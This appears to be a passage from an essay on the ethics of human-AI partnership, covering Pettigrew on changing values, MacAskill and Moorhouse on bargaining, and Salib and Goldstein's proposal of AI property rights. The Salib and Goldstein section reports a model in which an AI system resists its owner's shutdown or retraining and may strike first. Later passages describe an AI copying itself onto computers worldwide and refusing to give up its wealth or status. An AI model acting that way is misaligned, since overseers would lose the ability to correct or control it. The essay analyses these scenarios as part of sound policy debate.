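One possible fix is to require approval both before and after the change. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) considers this rule for governments that steer people's choices without removing any options. The partnership would fail this test because people today oppose it. But the same rule would have let slave owners block abolition.

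The rule can also approve bad choices. Pettigrew imagines someone without children who assigns a value of 128 to becoming a parent and 120 to staying child-free. If he becomes a parent, he will value that life at only 12 and the child-free life at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, yet he would be far better off staying child-free and slightly regretting it.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare how people would rate the life they actually get after each choice. How they would then rate the alternative doesn't count. To apply this to AI, we need to know the ratings behind the −4 and the +6, which might be these:

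| | Life with the arrangement | Life without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Later people, if society adopts it | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Later people, if society rejects it | 8 | 12 | −4 |

Adopting the arrangement scores 8(1 − *w*) + 10*w*, which is at most 10, while rejecting it scores 12. So the arrangement fails at every weight, although it passed the simpler test whenever *w* was above 0.4. Later people who had adopted it would be glad they had, but less satisfied than if they had rejected it.

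This is an improvement if we can compare the satisfaction of people who value different things. But an arrangement can still pass by producing enough satisfaction. If later people rated life with the arrangement at 30 instead of 10, it would pass whenever *w* was above about 0.18, even if their satisfaction came from skilful persuasion.

Pettigrew also allows people to give less weight to future selves whose values are very different from theirs. In his example, Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that in retirement he will want to keep the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks he should commit. The more strongly the retired Fernando wants the money, the further his values are from the present Fernando's and the less they count, so a stronger desire doesn't guarantee that his preference prevails. For societies, this would limit the effect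 of manufactured enthusiasm. But it would also discount moral learning, since a slave-owning society could ignore its abolitionist descendants for having such different values.

We need to find out how people came to approve of the arrangement. Ignoring all the approval it causes would also exclude approval based on what people learned from living under it. Suppose that people who grew up under the arrangement rate it at +6, but those who moved there as adults and have lived both ways rate it at −1. That gap would suggest that upbringing explains much of the approval, but wouldn't prove it, because people who move may differ from those who stay. Researchers would also have to check where both groups got their information, since even short conversations with chatbots can shift moral judgements.

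It also matters who shaped people's values. Pettigrew argues that a government shouldn't steer people into choices that will give them ends they wouldn't have set for themselves, even if they later endorse those ends. He compares such steering to compulsory party propaganda in schools, and extends the worry to others with great power over people's lives. That worry would seem to apply to a company whose AI system advises half a country and which also profits from running the country's courts.

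### Reflection and bargaining

Nobody would have to choose these weights if present and later people would reach the same values after enough reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would. People now agree about the importance of things like health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. They may stop agreeing once they have plenty of both and have to decide what to use them for. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

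AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers with different training, or ask only for advice that fits their existing religion or politics. Even if there is an objectively correct morality, it might seem so strange that people who learned about it wouldn't want to follow it. If there isn't one, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions after reflection.

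The essay is about whether humanity will achieve nearly the best possible future, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that doing so requires agreement on very specific values. People need much less agreement to run a hospital together, since patients who disagree about the meaning of life can still agree that a system kills too many people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Annie can stop littering in return for Bob recycling, and both will think the world has improved. On a cosmic scale, people with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a small group who want as much happiness as possible. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% to between 5% and 10% of what it could be.

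People who disagree about AI could also bargain. A religious town might keep human judges but let AI manage its electricity grid, while a neighbouring city uses AI judges and has people manage its grid. Neither has to persuade the other, and each can see how the other's arrangement works.

Bargaining can fail, however. Two groups have little to trade if they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. One side can threaten to do what the other most hates to extract concessions. A majority can ban things that matter a lot to a minority and hardly at all to itself. And if a few people hold all the power, most values won't be represented in the bargaining.

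### Gains from trade with AI

Humans and AI systems might also be able to bargain without sharing values. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving highly capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. This would be the most demanding form of partnership, in which AI has legal standing. They propose it to protect humans, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can feel anything.

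Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between an AI system and its owner as a prisoner's dilemma. The system is about as capable as a person and has goals its owner doesn't want. The law treats it as property, so the owner can switch it off or retrain it, which would stop it from achieving those goals. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and the owner has a reason to act before it can. In the model, attacking is each side's best move whatever the other does, though both would be better off with peace. Threatening the system with punishment adds little deterrence, since it already expects the owner to shut it down.

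A right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem either, they argue, because it helps the AI only by making humans worse off, and humans could break the promise later. Trade gives both sides a reason to stay peaceful. People might trade computing power for a cancer treatment, and each completed deal would make the next more valuable.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the losses from conflict with a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. On average, each would end up with half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

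But the terms of peace depend on each side's odds of winning a war. If the AI side had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from war and humans could expect 8%. Peace could still benefit both, but humans could get at most 28%. So the prospect of mutual gain can prevent a war without preserving an equal partnership, or even much of a say for humans.

Trade could continue after AI systems became better than people at every task. Suppose an AI can service a computer in one minute, while a person takes an hour. If the AI could use that minute for research worth $1,000 to it, it would gain by paying the person anything less than $1,000. This argument fails if the AI is short of something humans need to live, such as energy, and values it more than the person's work.

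Salib and Goldstein accept that property rights could increase the danger from AI if a moderately powerful system used its wealth to become so strong that it neither feared conflict nor benefited from trade. They would therefore forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight. They might also require the systems to report how they use computing power. A system with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. They would also deny AI systems broad privacy rights and the right to copy themselves freely.

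The argument depends heavily on the assumption that conflict with such systems is almost certain unless they have rights. If developers can make systems that don't resist correction, or can control them in other ways, giving them property could create a new danger. Laws such as Idaho's ban on AI personhood are also an obstacle to the proposal, although their sponsors were not thinking about this problem.

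Carlsmith's view of tolerance suggests limits for such a partnership. He contrasts a Nazi who is about to murder children with a law-abiding neighbour who likes to stack boxes of paperclips in her garden. It could be right to alter the Nazi's mind by force if nothing else would save the children. The neighbour's values are strange, but she is harming nobody, so people should leave her alone. On this view, an AI system could love different things from humans as long as it respected the boundaries that let others live as they choose. Humans would owe it similar restraint if its interests matter morally.

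### Terms that later people can change

If neither present values nor later approval can show whether partnership was right, people can choose arrangements that their successors can revise. For example, a law could let an AI system decide benefit claims for ten years, after which its authority would end unless the legislature renewed it. Supporters would then have to win a vote to keep the system, rather than opponents having to win one to end it.

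Suppose that an arrangement has a 60% chance of turning out well, worth +6, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, worth −10. If it is permanent, its expected value is −0.4. Now suppose that people can end it early if it goes badly, which limits the loss to −3, and that keeping this option open costs 1, perhaps to train human staff who can take over. The expected value becomes

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−3) − 1 = 1.4

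But this assumes that people notice when the arrangement is going badly. If the arrangement leads them to approve of it regardless, they will never end it. They will then suffer the full loss, plus whatever they gave up to keep the option of ending it, so the expected value falls to −1.4. Revisable terms therefore need independent records, critics who don't depend on the system, and some places that use different arrangements.

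A legal right to withdraw power also means little if nobody can use it. A hospital can cancel its contract for an AI system that diagnoses patients, but it probably won't if the last doctors who could diagnose without it retired twenty years ago. Some grants of power are even harder to reverse. Once a system has copied itself onto computers around the world, passing a new law won't remove the copies. An AI that has become rich and well armed may refuse to return to its old status. And if people create AI systems whose welfare matters, they can't simply discard those systems when the experiment fails. Carlsmith argues that humanity should become much wiser before it makes irrevocable choices about its long-term future.

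Revisable terms can also conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because an AI system has little reason to rely on property rights that humans could cancel next year. Foreign companies already face a milder version of this problem. They can't vote, but they usually trust that governments won't confiscate everything they earn, because governments want them to keep trading. People could keep the power to change the rules for future contracts with AI systems while honouring existing ones. This would give the systems some security, though less than permanent rights would.

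Autonomous systems that would be hard to remove call for caution, because later people can usually grant a power that was withheld but can't always take back one that was granted. But delay also does irreversible harm, because patients die whom a better system would have saved. Trying the system in some hospitals while others keep their doctors could help some of those patients now and let later people compare the results.
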